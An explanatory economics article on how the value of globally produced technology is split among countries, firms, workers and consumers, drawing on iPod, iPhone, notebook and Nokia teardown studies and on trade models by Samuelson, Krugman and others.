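# How the gains from AI and from offshored technology are divided between countries, firms and consumers

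## What there is to divide and how it is counted

Many everyday technologies are produced across several countries. A company designs a phone in one country, buys parts from half a dozen others, has it assembled where wages are low and sells it worldwide. Economists use the term offshoring for moving production, development or office work to another country, either within the same company or to a supplier. Electronics firms have done this for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) now follows a similar pattern. Its chips come from international supply chains, and people almost everywhere use AI models over the internet, but the companies that own the leading models are mostly in the United States and China.

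Who gains, and how much, depends on what one counts. The broadest quantity is the surplus, which is the total value that a product or technology creates above the cost of the resources used to make it. Buyers receive the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, which is called consumer surplus. Workers receive wages, but they gain only to the extent that the job pays better than the next best one open to them. Governments collect taxes. Owners receive profit, some of which may be rent, meaning profit above what would have been enough to keep the firm in business. If a chip designer would stay in business for a profit of $20 a chip but earns $50 because nobody else can make an equivalent, $30 is rent. Outsiders can also gain by learning from the technology, such as a local supplier who picks up a foreign customer's methods of quality control, or an engineer who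 leaves to start a rival firm. They usually pay nothing for what they learn, so this gain doesn't appear on any invoice.

### One device, counted several ways

In an invented example without taxes, a device sells for $300 to someone who would have paid $400, so the buyer's consumer surplus is $100. A factory in the assembling country puts the device together from $140 of imported parts and exports it for $150. The factory's value added, meaning its sales minus the inputs it bought from others, is $10. Of this, $7 goes to local workers as wages and $3 goes to the factory's foreign owners as profit. The other $150 of the shop price pays for freight, retailing and the brand owner's design, software, marketing and profit.

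| Item | Amount | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | $100 | In no official account |
| Shop price | $300 | Household spending in the buyer's country |
| Gross export | $150 | Trade statistics of the assembling country |
| Value added in assembly | $10 | GDP of the assembling country |
| Local wages | $7 | GDP and GNI of the assembling country |
| Profit of foreign owners | $3 | GDP of the assembling country, GNI of the owners' country |

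The well-known studies of Apple's iPod use the same arithmetic. A firm's or country's value capture is the part of the price it keeps as income. In these studies, the country that assembles the iPod captures $7 of the $300 price.

Value added and surplus are easy to confuse. The value added at every stage, from the mine to the shop, adds up to the $300 price. If the labour, materials and machines along the whole chain could have earned $240 in other uses, the surplus is the $400 the device is worth to the buyer minus $240, or $160. The buyer gets $100 of that, and everyone on the selling side shares $60. Similarly, the device raises the assembling country's GDP by the full $10 only if its workers and machines would otherwise have stood idle. If the workers are paid $7 but would have earned $5 elsewhere, they gain $2. Most published figures on who gets what from a technology measure value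 added or income, because statisticians can observe those.

### Exports and value added

Export statistics track goods across borders but don't reliably show who earned what. Customs offices record the full $150, although $140 of it was produced in other countries, which have already recorded the same parts as their own exports. The Japan Economic Foundation gives a simple example of this double counting. Country A exports goods worth 100 to country B, which adds 10 in value and exports them for 110. Recorded trade is 210, but the two countries together have produced only 110.

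To remove the repetition, economists combine trade data with input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. Tables that link many countries let them trace a finished product back through its suppliers and assign each dollar to the country where it was earned. In *Accounting for Intermediates*, Johnson and Noguera (2011) expressed the result as a ratio of value added to gross exports. For the invented device, the ratio is 10 to 150, or about 7%. Johnson and Noguera found lower ratios in countries that export mainly manufactures. They also found lower ratios for manufacturing than for services, mainly because manufacturers buy services whose value is then exported as part of the goods.

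That one assembly line is not representative of any whole economy. Domestic value added made up 77.6% of gross exports across 41 economies in 2024, according to *Global value chain repositioning* by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The foreign share was about 8% for the United States, 22% for Germany, 42% for Ireland and 65% for Luxembourg. These estimates are experimental. Full input-output tables take years to appear, so the OECD projects the latest years with statistical models, and the errors tend to be larger for small, specialised economies. A national average is also a poor guide to any single product, because it combines phones with wheat, tourism and insurance.

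### Where income arises and where it ends up

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value added by all producers resident in a country, plus taxes and minus subsidies on products. Gross national income (GNI) is the income of the country's residents, wherever the production took place. The rules for both come from the System of National Accounts, an international standard. Member governments recognised a new edition, which takes in globalisation and digitalisation, in the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a June resolution. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, a draft of that edition's introduction, defines GNI as GDP plus earned income receivable from the rest of the world, minus earned income payable to it. The assembling country has $10 of GDP from the device and owes $3 to foreign owners, so its GNI from the device is $7.

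Wages can cross borders as well as profits. *From gross exports to value-added exports to income exports* (Bohn, Brakman and Dietzenbacher, 2021) gives the example of Slovak commuters working in Poland, whose output counts towards Polish GDP and whose pay counts towards Slovak GNI. The paper estimates these cross-border income flows for 2014 and uses them to recalculate trade balances. The American deficit that year was 2.8% of GDP measured in gross trade, 2.5% in value added and 0.2% in income. Most of the reduction came from the move from value added to income, because Americans own so much capital abroad.

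The United States, for example, had a gross trade deficit of $89 billion with Mexico. Measured in value added, the deficit was $58 billion, partly because some Mexican parts went into American products that people in third countries bought. Measured in income, it was $40 billion, because American firms own many of the factories near the border. Income can also flow between two countries without any trade between them. When a Chinese household buys something made in France by a firm with American shareholders, some of the money becomes American GNI. Bohn and colleagues had to estimate many of these flows from incomplete data, so the direction and rough size of the correction are more reliable than any one bilateral figure.

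For a country that hosts a lot of foreign production, the correction goes the other way. Jones's *Harnessing trade and investment flows to boost productivity* reports that foreign-owned firms produce 73% of Viet Nam's exports. The Korean company Samsung alone accounts for about a fifth. Inputs bought locally can also come from foreign-owned firms. The government estimated in 2017 that Samsung's local purchases were around 30% of the value of its production in Viet Nam, but most of them came from foreign suppliers that had followed it there. The wages these suppliers pay Vietnamese employees count towards Viet Nam's GNI, but the profits belong to the owners abroad. Ireland, where foreign multinationals book very large profits, is the best-known case of a country whose GDP far exceeds its residents' income.

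Foreign affiliates (companies controlled by a parent in another country) produced output worth $25.6 trillion worldwide in 2023, nearly as much as all world trade in goods and cross-border services. Groups headquartered in OECD countries controlled around 85% of this output, according to the OECD's *Trends in Global Value Chains*. That share measures control rather than income, because output includes inputs that the affiliates bought from others, and a company's shareholders may not live in the country where it has its head office.

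GNI is a national total, so it is the same whether the $7 goes to seven workers or to one landlord. It is also gross, meaning that it does not subtract the wear on machinery. If $1 of the factory's $3 profit replaces worn-out equipment, the owners are only $2 better off. The United Nations draft calls net measures conceptually superior for this reason and encourages countries to publish them alongside the gross ones, but most international comparisons still use GDP or GNI.

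### Gains that arrive through prices and know-how

Suppose a competitor appears and the device now sells for $250. The buyer's surplus rises from $100 to $150, while recorded spending on the device falls by $50. But statisticians remove price changes when they calculate GDP growth in volume terms, so a price cut on a familiar product need not look like a decline. New and free products are harder to adjust for, since there may be no earlier price to compare. The people who compile national accounts advise that GDP cannot directly measure well-being, and the United Nations repeats this advice.

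Researchers have to estimate consumer surplus separately. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) did so with choice experiments designed to make honest answers the participants' best strategy, and used the valuations to build an extended measure of GDP. In an earlier version (2023), they estimated that Facebook contributed 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and improvements in smartphones about 0.63 points. Those contributions are large beside ordinary growth rates of two or three per cent, but the estimates rest on choices in an experiment rather than market prices, so they are less firm than figures for wages or exports.

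Prices also move gains between countries through the terms of trade, which are the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. A country that sells shirts at $10 and buys computers at $1,000 must export 100 shirts for each computer. If computers fall to $500, it needs to export only 50. Its people can then afford more, even though its factories are no more productive and the volume of its GDP has not changed. The country that exports the computers passes some of the gains from its technical progress on to foreign customers. The national accounts allow for this, and the United Nations draft distinguishes growth in real income, which includes the effect of the terms of trade, from growth in the volume of GDP, which does not.

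Know-how is the hardest gain to count. The usual indicator is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital used. If a factory reorganises its line and makes 1,050 devices a week instead of 1,000 with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 5%. If it had bought more machines to make the extra 50, some or all of the increase would be attributed to capital instead. Economists calculate TFP growth as the output growth left over after accounting for labour and capital, so it includes measurement errors and much else besides learning. It is still a useful check on the assumption that a country absorbs a technology by hosting the factories. Jones reports that capital accounted for 62% of Viet Nam's output growth between 2010 and 2022, and TFP for a little over one fifth.

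### Use and income are separate questions

How widely people use a technology is a separate question from who receives the income from it. Economists call the spread of a technology across countries technology diffusion, and they measure it by when the technology arrives and how intensively people then use it. If two countries both get their first mobile phones in 1995, and ten years later one has 90 phones per 100 people and the other has 20, the technology arrived in both at the same time but diffused much further in the first.

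The two answers can be far apart for a free online service. Statisticians value a commercial firm's output at its price, which is zero for a free service. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft on digitalisation, explains how such a service still enters GDP. Some platforms cover their costs by charging advertisers, who then recover the expense in the prices of their own products. Other suppliers cover the cost of a free basic version by selling a paid one.

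Suppose a free service has users in every country, but all its shareholders, staff and computers are in country A. In country B a million people use it, and each would pay up to $50 a year to keep it, so their consumer surplus is $50 million a year. Firms in B spend $10 million a year on advertising there. B's national accounts record the $10 million as an import of advertising services but omit the $50 million. The wages, profits and taxes that the $10 million supports all arise in A. (Real technology companies have some foreign shareholders and employees, but this does not change the result much.) The service has spread to every country, but the income from it goes to one. B's residents still receive something they value at five times what its firms pay, so it would be wrong to conclude that B has lost by the arrangement. But B cannot tax that surplus to pay for schools, as it could tax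 income.

A country can also earn income from making a product that its people don't get to use. The workers who assemble the $300 device earn their $7 whether or not anyone in their country can afford to buy one.

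## How the price of an iPod or iPhone is split between firms and countries

Electronics companies rarely reveal what they pay for parts, and they often require their suppliers to keep quiet too. Researchers therefore rely on teardown reports to estimate who earns what from a device. A specialist firm buys the product, takes it apart, identifies the maker of each part where it can and estimates the part's price. *Who Captures Value in a Global Innovation System?* (Linden, Kraemer and Dedrick, 2007) used one of these reports to estimate how much of the $299 price of an iPod, Apple's portable music player, each company and country kept. Later studies of phones and tablets used the same method.

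### From a parts list to shares of the price

The iPod studied was the 30-gigabyte video model of October 2005. The firm Portelligent had listed more than 400 parts in it and estimated their total cost, including assembly, at $144.40. The hard drive cost $73.39 and the display $20.39. Most of the other parts cost a few cents each.

A part's maker earns less than the part's price, because it has to pay for materials and production workers. Linden and colleagues estimated these earnings by multiplying the price by the supplier's gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct costs of making the goods. Toshiba, which supplied the $73 hard drive, had a gross margin of 26.5%, so it kept about $19. They credited this $19 to Japan, where Toshiba has its headquarters, even though Toshiba made the drive in China. They did the same for the other expensive parts whose suppliers they could identify.

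Distributors and retailers took an estimated 25% of the $299 retail price, or $75, which left a wholesale price of $224. After paying $144 for parts and assembly, Apple had $80 left.

| Who kept it | Country | Amount | Share of $299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | United States | $80 | 27% |
| Distributors and retailers | United States, if sold there | $75 | 25% |
| Toshiba (hard drive) | Japan | $19 | 7% |
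| Other Japanese suppliers (mainly the display) | Japan | $7 | 2% |
| Broadcom and PortalPlayer (main chips) | United States | $7 | 2% |
| Samsung (memory) | South Korea | $1 | under 1% |
| PortalPlayer's own suppliers | United States or Taiwan | $1 | under 1% |
| Costs not traced to a recipient | Various | $109 | 36% |

American companies therefore kept up to $163 of an iPod sold in the United States, or 55% of the price, and Japanese companies kept $26. Much of the American share depends on where the iPod is sold. If a Japanese chain had sold it in Tokyo, the $75 for distribution and retail would have gone to Japan, leaving Japan with $101 and the United States with $88.

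China hardly appears in the table. The factory there charged $3.70 for assembly, but it belonged to a Taiwanese company, Inventec, whose margin was about 11 cents. China's own gain came mostly as wages, and gross margins exclude the wages of production workers. Linden and colleagues thought that assembly in China added a few dollars at most. Wages for making parts in China would be extra, and they are an unknown part of the $109.

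Apple's $80 gross margin had to cover the salaries of its designers, managers and marketing staff before any of it became profit. In a later presentation, *Who Profits from Innovation in Global Value Chains?*, Dedrick counted about 41,000 iPod-related jobs in 2006. Around 27,000 of them were outside the United States, mostly in production. The United States had only 30 production jobs but about 6,100 professional ones, and its workers earned more than twice as much in total as all the foreign workers combined. Counting wages would therefore raise China's share somewhat without changing the order of the countries.

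The method also leaves out consumer surplus, because it starts from the price that buyers paid.

### Notebook computers

Apple's share was unusually large for an electronics brand. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden applied the same method to notebook computers in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?* Their main example was a Hewlett-Packard (HP) business notebook that sold for $1,399 in 2005. HP received about $1,189 and had $333 left after paying for parts and assembly, a gross margin of 28%, compared with Apple's 36% on the video iPod. Two of HP's suppliers kept a much larger share of what they were paid. Microsoft kept about $85 of a $100 Windows licence, and Intel kept about $122 of the $205 that HP paid for its chips.

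The gross margins of Apple and the PC brands differ fairly little. Dedrick and colleagues note that the average gap, about nine percentage points, is less than half the standard deviation among large electronics firms. Operating margins, which also subtract the costs of research, marketing and administration, differ more. Across all their products in 2005, Microsoft had an operating margin of 36.6%, Intel 31.1%, Apple 11.8% and HP 4.0%. Apple and HP spent nearly the same share of their sales on research and development, so that spending doesn't explain the gap between them.

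These figures also help distinguish a large share of the price from rent. Dedrick and colleagues called a margin "supernormal" if it was more than one standard deviation above the average for leading electronics firms. Microsoft and Intel were above that threshold, while Apple was well below it. Apple received the largest share of the iPod's price but was not yet unusually profitable as a company, though the iPod probably earned more than its average product.

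The brand owner's share is what remains after subtracting everyone else's, so it depends heavily on the estimate for distributors and retailers. For a Lenovo ThinkPad priced at $1,479, Dedrick and colleagues assumed that they took 15%, which left Lenovo $382. In a presentation, Dedrick assumed that they took 25% of the price of a Lenovo notebook that also sold for $1,479, which left Lenovo $212. Even with the $212 figure, China captured over 20% of the wholesale price, because Lenovo is a Chinese company.

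### Phones and tablets

By 2010 Apple's share had grown. In *Capturing Value in Global Networks*, Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick (2011) estimated that Apple kept $321 of the $549 price of an iPhone 4 and $150 of the $499 price of an iPad. Chinese workers received $10 or less per device, and the researchers knew of no Chinese supplier of parts for either product. Korean companies kept $26 of the iPhone's price and Japanese companies kept $3. The Korean companies had overtaken the Japanese ones partly because flash memory had replaced the hard drive.

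The iPhone's 58% is not directly comparable with the iPod's 27%. A customer paid $199 for the phone, and the telephone company paid Apple the other $350 in return for the customer's two-year contract. The telephone company also handled the sale, so shops took no separate cut. Kraemer and colleagues note that telephone companies earned several times as much gross profit from a contract as the phone's maker did. Apple's share of everything the customer paid over two years was much smaller than 58%.

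The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, published estimates for three phones from 2016 in *Smartphones* (2017), based on further work by Dedrick and Kraemer.

| Share of retail price | Video iPod | iPhone 4 | iPad | iPhone 7 | Samsung Galaxy S7 | Huawei P9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand owner | 27% | 58% | 30% | 42% | 34% | 42% |
| Distribution and retail | 25% | none | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
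| Identified labour in China | not estimated | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Huawei, a Chinese company, kept the same percentage of its phone's price as Apple did, so China's small share of an iPhone's price has more to do with who owns the brand than with making phones in China. But Apple earned far more in dollars, with a gross profit of $67.8 billion on its two main models in 2016, compared with $3.8 billion for Huawei's comparable phones. Apple sold about 215 million phones at average prices of $748 and $809, and Huawei sold 25 million at $298 and $449.

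### Why some companies keep more

Dedrick and colleagues explain these differences partly with the economist David Teece's 1986 theory of why inventors often fail to profit from their products. Timing is one factor in the theory, because once an industry settles on a standard design, brands find it hard to stand out and have to compete on price. Notebooks had reached this point by the early 1990s, and Microsoft and Intel controlled the standards that every PC maker used. Digital music players had no settled design when the iPod appeared in 2001, so Apple was free to choose how the device, its software and later its music shop would fit together.

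Apple's music shop was what Teece calls a complementary asset, something else a product needs to be useful. Songs from the shop carried a copy protection system that Apple refused to share with other companies, so a customer who had bought a hundred songs had good reason to buy another iPod. HP had no similar way to keep its customers, because someone replacing an HP notebook with a Dell could keep the same programs and printer. Apple also collected fees from companies whose accessories used its connector.

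For the iPod, Dedrick and colleagues give less weight to patents than to secrecy, design skill and control of the connections between the iPod, its software and the shop. Apple did pay a rival, Creative Technology, $100 million to settle a patent lawsuit over the iPod's user interface. In phones, patents bring in money more directly. WIPO estimates that licence fees for patented technology made up about 5% of the retail price of each of the three phones, and some of this went to companies that make no phones.

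Within a supply chain, the split depends on how easily each side can replace the other. Microsoft had over 90% of its market and Intel 80%, while no PC maker had 20%. Toshiba's hard drive made up half the iPod's factory cost, but it was a standard part, and Toshiba's operating margin was only 3.8%. Contract assemblers were also easy to replace, since a brand could switch assemblers with its next model. Low-cost electronics manufacturers earned little of the profit, contrary to what Teece had expected, because so many factories could do the same work.

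These theories are plausible, but Dedrick and colleagues say they used them to organise their findings and did not test them. PortalPlayer, which made the iPod's main chip, should have had little bargaining power because Apple's assemblers accounted for 93% of its sales, yet its gross margin was 45%. Dedrick and colleagues suggest that Apple may have paid well because it knew PortalPlayer was fragile. But if a supplier's weakness can explain a high margin as well as its strength can, the theory is hard to prove wrong. Later events fit the theory better. In 2006 Apple began designing iPods without PortalPlayer's chips, and a larger chip company bought the struggling firm.

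Apple has since taken over more of this work. In *Infographic*, a teardown summary from Counterpoint Research, Bai (2025) estimates that Apple's own components made up 40% of the iPhone 16e's component cost, the highest share in any iPhone. Designing its own modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network, saved Apple about $10 a phone.

### The iPhone in trade statistics

China's gross exports of iPhones are worth far more than the value it adds by assembling them. *How the iPhone Widens the United States Trade Deficit* (Xing and Detert, 2010) reports that the iPhone 3G cost $178.96 to make, of which assembly in China accounted for $6.50. Americans bought 11.3 million iPhones in 2009, so China's recorded exports of iPhones to the United States came to about $2 billion. Subtracting the $121.5 million of parts that American suppliers provided leaves a US deficit with China of $1.9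 billion, but the assembly work was worth only $73 million.

Trade in value added counts what one country produces and another finally buys. By this measure, the United States had a deficit with China of about $73 million in iPhones, the value of the Chinese assembly. Xing and Detert subtracted this from the $121.5 million of American parts and concluded that the United States had a surplus of $48 million. Those parts should not count as exports to China, because they went there only to come back inside phones for American customers. The $73 million is probably too low, because it treats every part as made outside China. Kraemer and colleagues note that foreign-owned factories in China did the final work on many components, including batteries and touchscreens.

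Many American politicians and economists at the time wanted China to let its currency rise, which would make Chinese exports more expensive. Xing and Detert calculated that a 20% rise would add only $1.30 to the cost of making an iPhone, because it would affect only the small share of the cost that came from assembly in China.

Chinese companies later began supplying parts. Xing (2019), in *How the iPhone widens the US trade deficit with China*, identified ten of them in the supply chain of the iPhone X, including makers of the battery pack and the circuit boards. Together they contributed $104, about 25% of the $409.25 parts bill and roughly a tenth of the phone's $1,000 price. Trade statistics recorded a US deficit of $332.75 on each phone after subtracting American parts, more than three times the Chinese contribution.

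The jump from $6.50 to $104 overstates the growth in China's share. The $6.50 is the cost of work that a Taiwanese company did in China. The $104 is the price of what Chinese-owned companies supplied, including any materials and components they bought from others. One of these companies supplied its circuit boards through an American company it had acquired.

China's share is much smaller in other teardowns. When the Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the Tokyo research firm Fomalhaut Techno Solutions took apart an iPhone 12 in 2020, they attributed less than 5% of its value to Chinese parts and 26.8% to Korean ones, according to Display Daily's *iPhone 12 teardown showcases South Korean parts makers*. China's share is unlikely to have fallen from 25% to under 5% in three years, so the two studies probably used different rules for deciding which parts are Chinese. In a later Nikkei analysis of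 the iPhone 15, Korea's share was close to 30% and China's had fallen again, according to Asia Business Daily's *Opening the iPhone 15... 30% of its components are 'Made in Korea'*.

### How good the part prices are

Nikkei and Fomalhaut also estimated that the parts of an iPhone 15 Pro Max cost $558 (Knight, *iPhone 15 Pro Max cost Apple 12% more in parts*), which the Apple news site Cult of Mac put at 47% of the selling price. Parts and assembly made up a similar share of the iPod's price in 2005, 48%, although the iPhone figure leaves out assembly. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max Teardown* found that the phone's parts cost about 3% more than those of Samsung's rival Galaxy S25 Ultra, so Apple's profits don't seem to depend on using cheaper parts than Samsung.

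Teardown firms can't see Apple's contracts. They generally use standard market prices, as the news site AppleInsider explains, but a company that orders parts for many millions of phones can negotiate lower ones. WIPO mentions a similar problem with the Galaxy S7's display, which the teardown valued at $55. Samsung bought the display from its own subsidiary, so the real cost may have been lower. These errors mostly overstate the cost of parts, and when they do, the brand owner keeps more than the studies report.

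### A Nokia phone measured by value added

Crediting all of a company's margin to its home country is a bigger simplification. *Who Captures Value in Global Supply Chains?* (2011), by Ali-Yrkkö, Rouvinen and colleagues at a Finnish institute, examines it using the Nokia N95, a 2007 smartphone. The researchers took one apart, bought a Portelligent report and interviewed sixteen people from the industry. Instead of gross margin, they used value added, calculated as operating profit plus depreciation and all labour costs, including production workers' wages.

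The Nokia phone cost €546 before tax. Nokia's value added was €269, or about half of that. Retailers accounted for 11%, the direct suppliers of parts for another 11%, and those suppliers' own suppliers for 19%. Final assembly, which Nokia did itself in Finland and China, accounted for 2%. For this phone at least, assembly's share was therefore small even with wages included.

Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues then divided the value between countries. When they credited each company's value to its headquarters, as the iPod study had done, Finland received 47%. When they went by where each company had its workers, equipment and research, Finland received 34%. Their preferred estimate, 39%, adjusted the second method for differences in productivity and left a tenth of each company's value at its headquarters. Compared with that estimate, the iPod method would have overstated Finland's share by about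 eight percentage points, but Finland has the largest share either way. Even when Nokia assembled the phone in China and sold it in the United States, the European Union kept 51% of the value.

This study is only a partial check on the American work, because it relied on the same teardown firm for many prices and divided the suppliers' suppliers between regions largely by assumption. It also concerns a company that did much of its research and management at home. WIPO warns that crediting a company's profits to its home country may be less safe for Apple, which reported less than half of its operating income in the United States in 2017.

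A firm's profits can also belong mostly to shareholders outside the country where it has its headquarters. About €89 of Nokia's €269 was operating profit, and investors outside Finland, mainly American institutions, held over 90% of the company's shares.

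## What importing countries gain and lose when production and know-how move abroad

A country gains when foreign producers get better at making what it imports, because its terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) improve. It may lose when they get better at making what it exports, since its terms of trade can then worsen. Apple encountered both developments in China. It had the iPod assembled there cheaply, but by 2016 it also had a Chinese rival, Huawei, which designed its own phones.

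### Samuelson's two countries and two goods

Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization*, worked through both cases with one set of invented numbers. At the time, many Americans feared losing office jobs to India and factories to China. Some prominent economists had replied that the winners from trade always gain more than the losers lose, and Samuelson wanted to correct them.

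In Samuelson's example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Americans are therefore 40 times as productive as Chinese workers in good 1, but only 2.5 times as productive in good 2. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. He measures a country's real income as the square root of the product of the quantities of the two goods it consumes.

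Without trade, each country puts half its workers into each good. The United States makes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, which gives a real income of 50, or 0.5 per worker. China makes 25 units of good 1 and 100 of good 2, which also gives 50, or 0.05 per worker. With free trade, the United States makes only good 1, China makes only good 2, and each produces 200 units. They trade 100 units for 100, which doubles real income per worker in both countries.

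Now suppose Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which China already exports. China makes 800 units, and the price falls to a quarter of its previous level. The United States still sells 100 units of good 1 but receives 400 units of good 2 for them. American income doubles again, although Americans produce no more than before. The United States gets half of the increase in world income, entirely through cheaper imports.

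How much a country passes on in this way depends on its customers. If they want little more of good 2 even when it is cheap, its price has to fall further before they will buy all 800 units. In one version of Samuelson's example, the price falls to a sixteenth, which leaves China with a fifth of world income instead of half and makes it worse off than before its own improvement.

In the case that caused the controversy, Chinese workers instead get better at making good 1, and output per worker rises from 0.05 units to 0.8. A worker in either country can now make four times as much of good 1 as of good 2. Trade stops because neither country can get a better exchange abroad than at home.

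| | US income per worker | Chinese income per worker | Units of good 1 Americans give up for one unit of good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| China improves at good 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| China improves at good 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 |

World income rises from 200 to 250 in this last case, but the United States loses everything it had gained from trade. A smaller Chinese improvement would not hurt the United States if it left Chinese workers able to make less than 0.2 units of good 1 each, because they would still earn more by making good 2 and trade would not change.

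Most people worry about too many imports, so it may seem odd that the harm comes from trade stopping. Samuelson therefore added a more realistic example with a third good, which both countries make in equal amounts at first. Chinese productivity in good 3 then doubles. American firms switch from making it to making good 1, so trade increases, and American real income falls by 20.6%. Good 3 costs Americans no more than before. But a unit of good 2 now costs two units of good 1 instead of one, because some Chinese workers have moved from good 2 to good 3 and more Americans are making good 1. Americans can therefore afford only half as much of good 2.

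In this example, the Chinese improvement lowers Americans' real income from 52.9 to 42.0, but closing the border would lower it further, to 33.3, because Americans would have to make everything themselves. Samuelson drew no protectionist conclusion from his examples and thought that tariffs usually do more harm than good. But he did think that competition from low-wage imitators had slowed American growth, much as New England had earlier lost its textile and shoe factories to the American South.

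### The reply from Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan

In *The Muddles over Outsourcing* (2004), Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan agree with Samuelson that growth abroad can harm a country, but they consider the probability of it harming the United States negligible.

One of their reasons is that foreigners buy more as they grow richer, and this extra demand can raise the price of American exports by more than the new competition lowers it. The economist Harry Johnson had worked out both effects in the 1950s, when Europeans were worried about American growth. Another reason is that countries with similar skills still trade heavily, because they specialise in different versions of the same product or service. Bhagwati and colleagues expected India to run call centres while the United States sold more valuable services. They also thought it close to ludicrous to expect India and China to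 train 300 million skilled workers quickly.

The point about similar countries is a good objection, because Samuelson's model has only one version of each good. If China and America both make phones, they have no reason to trade phones in the model, but real buyers may want both countries' versions. The argument about education is weaker, since it only concerns how soon the competition will arrive. Huawei was selling phones in the same market as Apple about a dozen years later, although one company's success doesn't show that American national income fell.

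Part of the disagreement came from the word "outsourcing". Samuelson's example was his New York bank, which had moved its telephone service from South Dakota to Bombay. Bhagwati and colleagues treat that as an ordinary import of a cheaper service, and they give three models of such imports. They treat what happens when India acquires new skills as a separate question.

The simplest model has one product, made with labour and capital, and firms that can hire foreign workers online at a fixed wage. Suppose 100 domestic workers earn $20 an hour and foreign workers with the same skills cost $16. Domestic pay falls to $16, and at that wage firms also hire 20 people abroad. Domestic workers lose a total of $400 an hour. The owners of capital gain that $400 plus about $40 from the extra output, so the country as a whole is about $40 an hour better off, a tenth of what the workers lost.

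In another of their models, the country already exports goods in large quantities. Offshoring cuts its export industries' costs, so they sell more and the price of its exports falls. The country can lose more from that lower price than it saves on labour. In a third model, nobody loses. A service that people could previously buy only at home can now be bought more cheaply from abroad, while the prices of other traded goods still determine wages. The people who used to provide the service find work in other industries at the same pay, and everybody pays less for it.

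Panagariya (2005) later told a US commission that the conventional case for free trade survives the arguments about outsourcing. That case compares trade with no trade, while Samuelson compares trade before and after a foreign country becomes more productive. He can therefore be right about the loss without refuting the case for trade.

### New products and old ones

China's productivity improves only once in Samuelson's model, but in Krugman's (1979) *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, know-how keeps spreading. One country, usually called the North, keeps inventing products. Another, the South, can't make them at first but gradually learns how, for example by supplying foreign companies.

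The lecture slides *The Krugman model with product innovation* present a version in which one worker makes one unit of any product, and competition keeps each product's price equal to the wage where it is made. Northern wages are higher, so a product moves South as soon as people there know how to make it. Northern workers earn more only because they make things that nobody else can make yet. Their extra pay is a kind of rent, which in this model they receive as wages rather than going to companies as profits. They lose it on each product that the South learns to make, so the North must keep inventing new products to keep its wages higher.

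If each country's labour supply has to match the demand for its products, the wage gap is

Northern wage ÷ Southern wage = [(new products ÷ old products) × (Southern workers ÷ Northern workers)]^(1/σ)

Here "new" products are those that only the North can make, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products when prices change. Suppose the North's inventions increase the total number of products by 4% a year, and each year the South learns to make 1% of the products that are still new. Eventually there will be four new products for every one that the South can make. If the two workforces are equal in size and σ is 2, Northern workers will then earn twice as much as Southern workers. If the South learns twice as fast, Northern workers will earn only 1.4 times as much.

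A smaller wage gap does not necessarily make Northerners poorer, because they also buy the products whose production has moved South. The next table uses the same assumptions and a fixed total of 100 products. It sets the Northern real wage at 100 for the case where the South makes nothing.

| Products the South can make | Northern wage ÷ Southern wage | Northern real wage | Southern real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
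| 5 | 4.4 | 117 | 27 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 121 | 51 |
| 33 | 1.4 | 114 | 80 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |

The first products to move make Northerners richer, because Southern workers make them for much lower pay. As more products move, Southern wages rise and the savings shrink, while the North has fewer products left to earn rent on. With these numbers, Northerners are best off when the South makes about 15 of the 100 products. Southern workers gain with each step down the table, as more products move.

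*Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, assumes that the North keeps innovating and the South copies without paying. Under these assumptions, the North can gain from copying even though it stops making the copied product and has to import it, but only if the South's workforce is small enough compared with the North's.

Krugman's model also takes the pace of invention as given. If companies invent less because they expect rivals to copy them sooner, faster learning hurts the North more than the table shows, and eventually hurts the South too, since it has fewer new products to learn. The speed of learning probably also differs between industries, and where know-how spreads quickly, a leading country has little time to profit from being ahead. Sampson's *Technology Gaps, Trade, and Income* traces countries' specialities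 partly to differences in how efficiently they innovate.

### Offshoring one task at a time

Companies often move part of a production process abroad and keep the rest at home. In American goods-producing industries, imports rose from 7% of all inputs in 1972 to 18% in 2000. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2008) argue in *Trading Tasks* that when tasks become easier to move abroad, the wages of the workers who do them can rise as a result.

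In the 2006 working paper, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg rank the tasks that low-skilled workers do from easiest to hardest to offshore. Every task takes more labour abroad than at home, because giving instructions and sending back the results takes extra work. A company offshores tasks up to the point where the extra labour cancels out the savings from the lower wage.

Suppose the wage for low-skilled work is $20 at home and $5 abroad. The task that is easiest to offshore takes twice as much labour abroad and the hardest takes twelve times as much, with the others spaced evenly between them. Companies will offshore every task that takes less than four times as much labour abroad, which is a fifth of the tasks. The low-skilled tasks then cost 95% of what they would cost if they were all done at home.

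In this example, better communications cut the foreign labour needed for each task by 10%. Companies send more tasks abroad, so some domestic workers have to find other work. But companies also save money on the tasks they had already offshored, without displacing anyone. Industries that use a lot of low-skilled labour save the most. They expand and compete for domestic workers until wages have risen enough to use up the saving. In a small economy that takes world prices as given, the domestic wage rises by about 2%, even though the share of tasks done abroad rises from a fifth to a quarter.

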